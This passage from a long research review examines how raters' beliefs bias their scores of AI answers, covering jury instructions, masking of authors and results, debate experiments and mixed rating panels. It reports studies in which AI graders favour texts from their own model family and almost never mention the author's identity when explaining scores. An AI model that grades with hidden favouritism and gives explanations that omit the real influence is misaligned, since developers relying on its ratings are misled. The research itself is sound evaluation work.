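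*Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) lists 33 published experiments on such instructions. Some instructions worked, some failed and some backfired. Many lawyers and psychologists have concluded that such instructions are useless, but Sklansky, a law professor, disagrees and thinks the experiments tend to underrate them. Some experiments compared instructed jurors only with jurors who had never heard the evidence, which can show whether an instruction removed the evidence's influence completely, but not whether it reduced it. Others used very poor instructions. In one, the judge told jurors to use a previous conviction only as far as it helped to identify the bank robber, which is the use that the law is meant to prevent.

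Sklansky also noticed that later authors kept misreporting a 1973 experiment at the London School of Economics. Its mock jurors convicted more often when they heard that the defendant had a previous conviction for a similar crime, and an instruction eliminated the effect in both cases tested. Later papers described the instruction as working in only one case, only slightly, or not at all. Sklansky suspects that the scholars were fitting the result to what they already believed.

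A more recent experiment gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, had Americans listen to about five minutes of evidence against a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The case was deliberately ambiguous. In some versions the participants also heard of an illegal wiretap on which the man admitted the theft. Engel and colleagues report their results as odds, which convert to these percentages:

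| What the mock jurors heard | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| The same, with the explanation that it violated the man's constitutional rights | 83% |
| The same, with a warning that ignoring it is hard and a request to make an effort | 75% |
| The same, with 50 cents for matching the majority of people who hadn't heard it | 75% |

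Hearing the wiretap raised the share of guilty votes by 38 percentage points. The plain instruction reduced that increase by about a third, and the two best versions reduced it by about half. With around 88 people per instruction, the differences between the four versions could easily be due to chance. The groups without the wiretap and without an instruction also took part at different times from the rest, so the comparison isn't fully random. Still, the results match the review overall. The instructions helped, but none came close to making people vote as if they had never heard the tape.

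Jurors' failure to ignore a confession is perhaps not surprising. In Pickel, Karam and Warner's *Jurors' responses to unusual inadmissible evidence* (2009), mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence if it was neutral, but not if it was unusual. A rater's opinion about abortion or gun control is rarely neutral either, so it may also be hard to set aside.

### Why the judge's reason matters

*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes a 1997 experiment in which Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers tested whether it matters why a judge excludes evidence. The judge told some mock jurors to ignore a wiretap because the police had obtained it illegally, and told others to ignore it because it was unreliable. Those told it was illegal convicted more often than those told it was unreliable.

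Jurors who want the correct verdict have good reason to ignore an unreliable tape, because it is poor evidence of guilt. An illegally obtained tape may be excellent evidence, and a judge who tells jurors to disregard it is asking them to act as if they didn't know something they do know, for the sake of a rule about police conduct. Some jurors evidently care more about getting the verdict right, so they aren't being careless when they ignore the unreliable tape but use the illegal one.

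Steblay and colleagues found the same pattern across the studies they reviewed. Instructions worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence was illegal, and better when the judge said it was unreliable, was hearsay or had "no bearing" on the case. Engel and colleagues' table fits this pattern, since the explanation about constitutional rights worked no better than the bare instruction. But reasons don't always help. Sklansky lists an experiment in which mock jurors ignored a previous conviction when the judge simply told them to, but not when the judge explained the law.

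A rater's belief is more like the illegal tape than the unreliable one. A supporter of gun licensing thinks that licensing saves lives, and a line in the guidelines won't persuade them that this belief is unreliable. If the developer only tells raters to leave out their personal opinions, they may feel they are being asked to reward an answer they know to be wrong. The developer can do better by explaining why the opinion has no bearing on the question. For instance, when raters judge how well the evidence supports a conclusion, the guidelines can explain that they are being asked about the argument, not whether the conclusion is true.

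Blunt orders may also provoke resistance. In the 1950s, University of Chicago researchers found that mock jurors awarded more money against an insured driver when the judge told them to ignore the insurance than when nobody objected to its mention. Sandberg and colleagues give two common explanations. People may try to reassert their freedom to decide when they feel someone is restricting it, and trying to suppress a thought can make people think about it more, particularly when they already have a lot to keep in mind.

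### Before and after the jury talks

Most mock jurors vote without discussing the case. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, showed 288 college students a videotaped trial for robbery and murder. The students gave individual verdicts, but these students also deliberated afterward in groups of six and gave a group verdict. Some heard inadmissible evidence of guilt, some heard inadmissible evidence of innocence, and some heard neither.

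The evidence of innocence made convictions less likely, although the jurors were supposed to ignore it, while the evidence of guilt made no significant difference. Thompson and colleagues couldn't explain why only one kind mattered. They also varied whether the judge stressed the defendant's rights or the importance of an accurate verdict, and that had no effect.

The jurors had it backwards when they reported what had influenced them. Those who had heard the evidence of guilt thought it had influenced them, and those who had heard the evidence of innocence thought it hadn't. This is a problem for any remedy that depends on people noticing their own bias. A developer might learn very little by asking raters whether their opinions had affected their scores, and a rater who feels no influence has no reason to correct for it.

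Other experiments suggest that discussion helps. In *The effect of jury deliberations on jurors' propensity to disregard inadmissible evidence*, London and Nunez (2000) found that inadmissible evidence biased mock jurors less after they deliberated than before. Steblay and colleagues' review points the same way, but it includes only four tests of deliberation. According to Sklansky, one likely reason is that when a juror brings up the forbidden evidence, the others remind them to set it aside. A rater who scores answers alone has nobody to remind them.

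Sklansky also describes a 1994 experiment by Kerwin and Shaffer that resembles the raters' task. Jurors who were told to ignore a police officer's testimony and then deliberated changed their verdicts but not their private opinions about whether the defendant was guilty. So people can sometimes keep a belief without letting it decide their answer. The wording of the question also matters, because the same person can answer differently when asked for a verdict than when asked whether the defendant did it. Raters may similarly rely more on their own opinions when asked "Is this a good answer?" than when asked "Does the evidence in this answer support its conclusion?"

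### Combining several interventions

Sandberg and colleagues tried to build a better instruction with the multiphase optimisation strategy, a method from public health research. Researchers first test several components in every combination, then test the most promising one against current practice.

The intervention had four components. The jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence, and they wrote advice for future jurors on how to do so. The judge explained that the defendant's old conviction was inadmissible because old convictions are less relevant. The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction. This last component came from a 1997 experiment by Fein and colleagues, in which suspicion about why evidence had been introduced brought the conviction rate back to about that of people who had never heard the evidence.

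With 322 mock jurors and 16 combinations, no component had a significant effect alone. Only the combination of all four did. Sandberg and colleagues then tested that package on 624 new people, who read about a fatal shooting in a bar:

| Group | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Never heard of the old conviction | 43.5% |
| Heard of it, no objection | 44.7% |
| Heard of it, plain instruction to disregard | 46.5% |
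| Heard of it, instruction plus all four components | 37.2% |

Sandberg and colleagues call this early promise, but the evidence is weak. The package beat the plain instruction only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (*p* = 0.049), and the four groups did not differ significantly when tested together. The first experiment tested 15 effects and interactions without correcting for their number. Even if none of them were real, the chance of at least one "significant" result would have been about 54 percent.

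A bigger problem is that the old conviction barely changed the verdicts, so there was almost no bias for the package to remove. Engel and colleagues had also tried five versions of a criminal record before they switched to the wiretap, and none made a guilty vote significantly more likely. If the package did lower convictions, it probably did so in some other way. For instance, the defence lawyer told jurors that the prosecution had mentioned the old conviction because its case was weak, which is an argument for acquittal whether or not jurors have heard inadmissible evidence.

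### From ignoring a fact to ignoring a belief

A juror told to disregard a wiretap knows what to disregard, roughly when they heard it and which side it favors. A rater's own belief is much harder to isolate, because they have held it for years and it may affect what they think they see in an answer before they start to evaluate it.

*'They Saw a Protest'* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) showed this with a single video of a demonstration. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, participants played jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against the police officers who had broken up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had been threatening people and blocking the way into a building. Half the jurors believed the building was an abortion clinic and the protesters opposed abortion. The other half believed it was a military recruitment centre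 and the protesters opposed the ban on openly gay soldiers.

Everyone watched the same footage, but they didn't all think it showed the same protest. People with opposing cultural outlooks who thought they were watching the same protest disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened anyone. So did people who shared an outlook but thought they were watching different protests. Each outlook was harsher on a different cause, so neither the video nor a general dislike of protesters can explain the pattern.

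Kahan and colleagues varied the cause and not the instructions, so their experiment can't show whether a warning would have helped. But it suggests why simply asking people to be fair might fail. Participants who sincerely tried to be fair would report what they had seen, which already depended on the cause. Likewise, a rater who opposes gun licensing may find the evidence in an answer supporting it thin, without consciously marking the answer down because they disagree.

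### "Be fair" and "consider the opposite"

Five years after the death-penalty experiment, two of its three researchers tried to remove the bias they had found. In *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), supporters and opponents of the death penalty again judged studies of deterrence, but with different instructions.

Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) gives the wording of two instructions for readers judging a study. One told them to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence impartially. The other, which psychologists call "consider the opposite", told them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This second instruction corrected the bias more than the appeal to fairness did.

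Lord, Lepper and Preston had expected this, because they thought the bias came from a failure to consider other possibilities, not from a lack of good intentions. Readers who already believe they are being fair can follow an instruction to be fair without changing anything. "Consider the opposite" gives them a specific task that can reveal a mistake. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who has just accepted a study that found deterrence by comparing murder rates in neighbouring states has to imagine the same comparison showing no deterrence. They may then notice that they would have objected that neighbouring states differ in many other ways, and that this objection applies equally to the study they accepted. The instruction might therefore also correct the uneven search for flaws that Edwards and Smith found, because it prompts readers to check arguments they agree with as hard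 as those they oppose.

Raters who follow the instruction may set aside reasonable suspicion of a surprising result along with their bias. That does no harm when they judge how well an answer's evidence supports its conclusion, but they should keep their suspicion when they check whether a statistic is true.

The jury results are a reason not to expect too much of "consider the opposite". Engel and colleagues designed their 50-cent bonus partly in that spirit, since jurors could earn it only by working out how they would have voted without the wiretap. The bonus removed about half of the wiretap's effect, but so did warning jurors that the task was hard and asking them to try. Perhaps asking for effort works better with a wiretap because jurors know exactly what to resist. The 1984 paper, though influential, reports just two experiments with 150 people in total, and only one of the experiments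 was about evidence on a political issue.

An AI developer could easily adapt the instruction. Before scoring an answer that argues for gun licensing, raters would ask themselves whether they would give the same score to an answer that argued against it with evidence of the same quality. Imagining the opposite takes effort, and raters paid by the task may skip it. The developer could instead show raters the opposite case, for example with AI-written arguments for both sides.

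### Correcting too far

People who try to remove a bias have to guess how large it is. Suppose agreement adds one point to a rater's scores, but the rater thinks it adds two and takes two points off every answer they agree with. Those answers now score one point too low. In the formula for ratings, *b* has gone from 1 to −1, so the bias is just as large but in the opposite direction. If a rater had no bias to begin with, acting on a warning about bias can only make their scores less accurate.

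Psychologists call this overcorrection. In *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony* (2001), another mock-jury experiment with an incriminating wiretap, Sommers and Kassin predicted overcorrection mainly among people who enjoy thinking hard. Engel and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that instructions can cause overcorrection. If the prediction is right, the careful, conscientious raters a developer would most like to hire may also be the most likely to overcorrect.

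There is a hint of the same thing in Engel and colleagues' own data. Hearing from a coworker that the defendant had a criminal record didn't make people more likely to convict. But when the judge warned them that such information is hard to ignore and asked them to make an effort, about 40 percent voted guilty, compared with 56 percent of those who had never heard of the record. They seem to have corrected for an influence that wasn't there. The difference isn't statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, so it could be chance. Sandberg and colleagues' package also brought convictions below the level among people who hadn't heard of the old conviction, but that could be chance too.

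Telling raters to "consider the opposite" should carry less risk of overcorrection than warning them about bias, because they compare two judgements instead of subtracting an unknown amount from one. Raters who would have given the opposite answer the same score don't need to adjust their score.

These findings from jurors and readers of deterrence studies may not apply to raters of AI answers, who may score hundreds of answers under one set of guidelines and stop noticing the instruction after the first few. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters from both camps to receive no instruction, an appeal to fairness or "consider the opposite" before they score the four gun-licence answers. The developer should estimate *b* for each rater, early and late in the job, because an average near zero could come from a mix of raters who still favour their own side and others who have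 overcorrected.

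## What hiding the source or the results achieves

Hiding information from raters may work better than telling them to ignore it once they know it. An AI developer might want to hide who wrote the answer, who asked the question, and what the answer concludes.

Hiding the author of an answer, which researchers call masking, is easy. A developer can leave off the model's name, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did when they asked Americans which way political answers leaned. Hiding the user is harder. If a user mentions belonging to a gun club, the developer can delete that line, and raters who don't know the user's side can't reward the model for taking the user's side. But the answer may also mention the club, and raters sometimes need to know who is asking, since a good answer for a lawyer may be a poor one for a child. The developer can't hide the user at all when users rate answers to their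 own questions.

An answer's conclusion contributes most to the belief effect and is the hardest part to hide. An answer that recommends gun licensing has to include that recommendation, and if the developer cuts it, the rater can usually guess it from the evidence.

### Hiding the author

Kanu Okike and colleagues tested the effect of hiding authors' identities from referees at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, one of the two journals in Emerson and colleagues' experiment. All 119 referees received the same fake paper, about communication and safety during surgery. Some saw no information about its authors, while the others read that it came from two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons at prestigious institutions, according to Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*.

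Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) reports that the 62 referees who saw the authors' names were 19 percentage points more likely to recommend acceptance than the 57 who didn't. They also gave scores about one point higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of eight categories, including methods. Seeing the names made no difference to how many of the five planted errors the referees reported, which averaged fewer than one in both groups.

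No referee saw the paper under unknown authors' names, so the experiment can't show whether being unknown hurts authors as much as fame helps them. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) cites a similar experiment by Huber and colleagues in which a Nobel laureate's name made even the writing seem clearer.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of older randomised trials in medicine, reports that hiding authors' names from referees had no clear effect on the quality of their reports or on how often they recommended rejection. The estimate for rejection was very uncertain: masking could have cut the odds by more than half or raised them by half. The overall rejection rate may also stay the same even when masking reduces bias. If famous names raise scores and unknown names lower them, masking will lower scores for famous authors and raise them for unknown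 ones, and the two changes may cancel out. A more recent three-year randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* did find less bias when referees didn't know who the authors were, as reported in ScienceBlog's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*.

Masking fails if referees can guess the author. In one older trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, masking succeeded for only 73 percent of referees. Anonymous essay marking has the same weakness, because handwriting or subject matter may identify the student. It should still reduce bias about who the student is, such as the caste bias Hanna and Linden found, but not bias about the opinions in the essay.

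Raters of AI answers usually know that a machine wrote them, even if they don't know which one. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested whether this sort of knowledge affects how people judge reasoning. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because it is traditional. Different participants saw the same comments under different labels. These are the average scores, out of 5, for the comments with a fallacy:

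| Label | Score for flawed comments |
|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human help | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI help | 3.37 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Good reasoning raised a comment's score by about 1.4 points when there was no label, but by only about 0.5 when the comment was labeled as human-written. In the formula for ratings, the human label reduced *q*, the reward for quality. People who thought they were reading a human's work also finished sooner, which suggests they read less critically.

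People who believed that AI had written the comments judged them much like people who had been told nothing, which is fairly good news for AI developers. However, Nahar and colleagues deliberately chose neutral topics, so their experiment doesn't show how readers judge comments they disagree with.

### Hiding the name of a party

A name can also reveal which side a text is on. An AI answer about immigration might quote a politician, and a rater who dislikes the politician's party may read the quotation less charitably. The developer could replace the party's name with an X.

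Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested hiding the source with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read short statements by political parties and said whether the party was in favour of a policy, against it, or had taken no stance. The researchers randomly varied whether the statement named the party or "X", and whether it was clear or vague. One clear American statement was that Republicans "say immigration should be made more difficult". In the vague version, they "say many immigrants are crossing our borders", which strictly speaking takes no position.

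Nearly everyone identified the clear stances correctly. Van der Velden and colleagues measured how far each participant stood from the party on a left-right scale and found that this distance had almost no effect on accuracy. By their estimate, moving from one end of the scale to the other would change the chance of a correct answer by two percentage points at most. They also checked whether agreeing with the position in the statement or having voted for the party mattered, and found no ideological bias in either case.

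With vague statements, distance from the party sometimes made a difference of 5 to 10 percentage points. But its direction depended on the country and on whether the researchers counted "no stance" as the only right answer, so it is hard to draw any conclusion.

Masking the party did not reduce the effect of ideology in either country. But there was almost no bias to remove, just as the jurors in Sandberg and colleagues' study had hardly reacted to the old conviction, so the result doesn't prove that masking is useless against bias.

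Masking did seem to help in another way. In an unplanned analysis by van der Velden and colleagues, vagueness lowered the share of correct answers by about 45 percentage points when participants saw the party's name, but by only about 30 when they saw an X instead. People who read that Republicans are talking about immigrants crossing the border can infer a stance from what they know of Republicans, but without the name they have to rely more on the words. Still, about 80 percent of participants read a stance into the vague statements when the party was masked, compared with 85 percent when it was named. On immigration, masking didn't improve accuracy.

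Whether filling in the rest is a mistake depends on the task. Researchers should hide the party if they want to know what a sentence literally states, but not if they want to know how the public will understand it, because the public will see the name. In an AI answer, a source's name may also be evidence of quality. A rater can't judge whether a homicide figure comes from a reliable body if the developer has replaced its name with an X.

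Raters showed almost no bias when labelling clear statements, but in the experiments on arguments, agreement changed ratings a great deal. This is probably because it is easier to name a stance fairly than to rate an argument fairly. The words "should be made more difficult" make a stance on immigration clear, and supporters and opponents have no reason to read them differently. An opponent loses nothing by admitting that a party holds the opposite view. But nothing in an argument settles whether it deserves 4 or 5 out of 7, so the rater has to decide how serious each weakness is, and beliefs can influence that decision. Raters may also find it unpleasant to concede that the other side has a strong argument. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that raters who can label political positions accurately can also score political answers fairly.

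### Hiding the conclusion

In results-free review, authors submit their research question and methods to a scientific journal without the results, and the referees decide on that basis whether the study deserves publication. The referees can't favour a welcome result because they don't know what the result is. Mahoney's version without results was an early example of such a paper.

*Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, an editorial in *BMC Psychology*, describes a pilot of two-stage peer review. Referees see the results only after they have approved the methods and the journal has provisionally accepted the paper. Button, Clark and colleagues write in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review* that the journal can then reverse its decision only if the results and discussion depart from the stated aims and methods without good reason. Otherwise,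 a referee who disliked the findings could object to methods they had already approved.

The pilots have shown that journals can run this kind of review, but not yet that it makes decisions fairer. At *BMC Psychology*, authors agreed to take part for 14 of the first 50 papers submitted, and six had received a first decision when Button and colleagues reported. They used no comparison group because they only wanted to find out whether a proper trial was feasible. *Comparative Political Studies* had already run a similar pilot in 2015, which Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) describe in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*. That pilot attracted 19 submissions and led to three published papers.

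*Of preferences and priors* provides better evidence that hiding results matters. It reports four studies with 4,010 participants in total. Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant piece of research before they knew whether its results suited their side, while others judged the same research knowing the results. The blind judgements served as an impartial benchmark, and those made with knowledge of the results differed from them in line with the participants' politics.

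The researchers also separated what participants already believed from what they wanted to be true, and found that each biased the ratings independently. The Bayesian defence doesn't apply to the bias from what participants wanted, because wanting a result to be false is not evidence against it.

Raters would probably find it hard to judge the reasoning in an AI answer this way. Researchers can describe how they collect their data without revealing what they found, but an answer about gun licensing usually can't be divided like that, because its reasons are mostly findings that each support one side. Findley and colleagues ran into a related limit when they received no submissions from scholars doing qualitative or interpretive research. They concluded that results-free review is better suited to experiments and comparisons across many cases. The same limit probably applies to many political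 answers by AI models, which are more like essays than experiments.

A developer could still hide some parts of an answer from raters. Suppose the answer argues that gun licensing saves lives because a study of ten states found fewer gun homicides after licensing laws took effect. The developer could have another AI model rewrite the sentence to say that gun homicides "changed" after the laws took effect. One rater would then score how much we can learn about licensing from a before-and-after comparison of ten states, without knowing which side the result supports. A second rater would see the original and check only whether the conclusion follows from the finding. If an AI system searches for studies before it answers, a rater could also judge its search plan before seeing what it found.

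Hiding the results from raters would take more work than asking for a single score, and the rewriting could introduce mistakes. Someone would still have to check that the cited study exists and found what the answer reports. The method would hardly work for arguments about values. If an answer argues that the right to own a gun matters more than a small reduction in deaths, there is no finding to leave out, and the rater will know from the first line which side the answer is on.

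### Hiding the source from AI graders

Developers now give much of the rating work to AI models, whose ratings can also depend on who supposedly wrote a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, from vaccine mandates to Taiwan. Each model then rated all 4,800 statements ten times, giving 192,000 ratings in total. It rated them once with no information about the author, and nine times after being told that the author was a particular AI model, an unnamed AI model, or a person, sometimes of a stated nationality.

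When no source was given, the models agreed closely, with average ratings above 90 out of 100 for nearly every combination of grader and writer. But when they read that "a person from China" had written a statement, all four lowered their ratings. Deepseek, a Chinese model, lowered its ratings most, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. It rated one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position. Similarly, Grok 2 lowered its rating of a call for universal public healthcare from 95 to 0 when the statement was attributed to an American.

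Germani and Spitale think the models were judging whether the statement matched the view they expected from a Chinese author, rather than expressing hostility to Chinese people. The prompt may have encouraged this by having the models rate their *agreement* with each statement instead of its quality. The ratings therefore don't directly test how AI graders score answers. The models' close agreement when no source was given also doesn't prove they were fair, because the four models were rating positions they had proposed themselves, and graders with the same slant would also agree with one another.

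Popov did ask about quality, and used much newer models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The models scored the writing in four documents on a scale of 0 to 10, and Popov changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". The average effects were mostly 0.2 points or less, but effects on single documents reached 0.85 points. Gemini, for instance, scored a sample exam answer 0.24 points higher under the name Chen than under Sergey, but a book extract 0.35 points lower. These two differences nearly cancel out in an average, but either could change which of two similar answers scores higher.

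In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, three AI models rated the logic of the comments almost the same whatever the label. So the effect of a label seems to depend on the model, the text and the question. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), for example, false labels shifted AI graders' choices of the best text by up to 50 percentage points, but their quality ratings by no more than 12.

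A developer can't rely on the graders' explanations to find this bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI graders favoured texts attributed to experts over those attributed to ordinary people, and ranked texts attributed to AI lower still. Yet they almost never mentioned the author when they explained their scores. Thompson and colleagues' jurors were just as unreliable in reporting what had influenced them.

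Deleting the label is therefore sensible and takes almost no effort, but it can't remove what a grader recognises in the text itself. Popov also had the graders score 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. Even with no author in the filename, Gemini scored texts from its own family 0.55 points higher than expected and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.34 points higher, while Claude scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the writing style as well, by having ten models judge sets of requirements for a story instead of finished prose. When the models didn't know who had chosen the requirements, they no longer favoured their own. A political position, like style, stays in the answer after the developer has deleted every name.

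AI graders have a practical advantage over people because they can judge the same text twice without remembering the first time. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends running an evaluation once with the source and once without. A developer could similarly test for a belief effect by reversing an answer's conclusion, as Deans-Browne and Singmann did with their reordered arguments, and having the model grade each version in a separate conversation.

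## Opposing arguments and panels with mixed beliefs

Instructions and masking are both meant to keep a rater's beliefs from affecting the score. A developer can instead counter the influence of those beliefs, either by showing each rater the case for both sides or by combining the scores of raters with opposing beliefs.

### Debate and consultancy

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the debater with the true answer should usually win.

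Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a coin toss decides whether a single AI system argues for the right answer or a wrong one. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. Ordinary rating is a little like consultancy, because an answer usually gives reasons for its conclusion and the rater sees no opposing argument.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used both procedures on claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

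1. The judge marked the claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. One copy of the model GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. Both could cite relevant sources.
3. The judge could question either debater.
4. The debaters and the judge went through three such rounds.
5. The judge marked the claim again, with a new confidence and a written reason.

In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy of GPT-4o, which defended whichever answer the researchers had given it.

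A developer could train a model on the judge's final verdicts instead of ordinary ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use of debate.

### Judges with opposed views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These 68 people judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies about claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature.

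| Judges | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right 10 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy. This advantage was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 among sceptics, which could be chance (*p* = 0.2). Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The advantage differed because consultancy, where judges heard only one side, made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

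The mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant too much. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, sceptics stuck to that answer 61 percent of the time and mainstream judges only 40 percent. An opposing debater gave mainstream judges some protection, as they went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of consultancies but only 9 percent of debates.

Judges also had a better idea of when they were right after a debate than after hearing one consultant. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Saying "50 percent" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

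The experiment may be weaker evidence about strong beliefs than its design suggests. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so a person's general outlook on COVID-19 can't have lowered their overall score much. The two groups might still have made the same number of mistakes on different claims, but we can't tell from these averages. The debaters also presented evidence that the judges hadn't seen, so some of the seven points may come from learning more about the subject.

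### When the model is usually right

Debate can more easily outperform a consultant that is wrong half the time, but the AI models people normally consult are right more often than that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and participants could discuss it with an AI model that they knew to be right most of the time. When asked directly by the researchers, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion.

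These participants had good reason to think that the model knew more than they did. That belief, rather than a political one, could have led them to trust the model even when it was wrong.

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. People who read them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the other participants and 75 percent for the model alone. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who read both arguments did better (*p* < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

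The opposing arguments seem to have worked by making people less deferential to the model. After talking to it, an undecided person would typically have become 83 percent confident in its answer without the arguments, and about 74 percent confident with them. The extra trust was usually warranted, so people who had read both arguments had worse Brier scores, 0.376 against 0.329.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the ratings are for. Someone who only wants the right answer might do best to believe the model, but a developer who hires people to find the model's mistakes should care much more about the one question in four that it gets wrong.

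Letting raters look things up may not stop them from deferring to the model either. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let 106 people research each question online for about 20 minutes. Participants became more confident in the model's answers afterwards, including the wrong ones.

### Debate on unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The experiments covered ten scientific subjects that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first said which of two general statements was true, for example whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or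 only paid for research into them.

In the debate about supersonic flight, the debater on the wrong side argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The other debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen people changed a wrong answer to a right one, and four changed a right answer to a wrong one. The *p*-value was 0.028 after correction for multiple tests, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. Among the 80 people who talked to a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

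These results don't quite establish that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started out less accurate than a coin toss, so it had more room to improve, and with groups this small the gap between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. The results by starting belief are weaker still. Accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent among people with the false general belief and from 62 to 70 percent among those with the true one, but neither change was significant on its own. Most people who started with the false belief still chose the wrong answer after the debate.

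### Cancelling errors and changing minds

Debate helps only if it changes a judge's mind, whereas a panel can produce fairer scores even if every member stays as biased as before, because opposite errors cancel in the average.

An invented panel has equal numbers of supporters and opponents of gun licensing, and each member adds one point for agreement, like the rater in the earlier example. Supporters give a strong answer in favour of licensing 6 and opponents give it 5, so it averages 5.5. A strong answer against licensing gets 5 from supporters and 6 from opponents, so it also averages 5.5. The weak answer on each side averages 3.5. The panel's average scores therefore rank the four answers by quality alone, although every member has a *b* of 1.

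Whether opposing biases cancel depends on the panel's make-up. If a share *s* of its members support licensing, the favourable answer will lead an equally good unfavourable one by *b* × (2*s* − 1) points, or 0.4 points when *b* is 1 and 70 percent are supporters. Equal numbers aren't enough if one camp is more biased. If *b* is 2 among opponents and 1 among supporters, an evenly split panel would favour the answer against licensing by half a point. Ditto and colleagues found that American liberals and conservatives are about equally biased, which is encouraging, although they expect the amount of bias to vary by topic.

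A majority vote can also remove the benefit of a mixed panel. Suppose three supporters and two opponents of a policy choose between two equally good answers, one for the policy and one against, and each rater picks the answer they agree with. The favourable answer wins three to two. If the developer records only the winner, this near-tie looks like a clear preference.

For numerical estimates, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose 30 percent of households in a town own a gun. If two people guess 20 and 40 percent, each has a squared error of 100, the variance is also 100, and the average is exactly right. If they guess 40 and 44, their average squared error is 148 but the variance is only 4, so the average of 42 is almost as wrong as they are. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial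 and evolutionarily stable* describes the economist Scott Page's result, based on this reasoning, that a crowd outperforms its average member by more when its members differ more. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everybody shares, so if both camps overrate long answers, a balanced panel will overrate them too.

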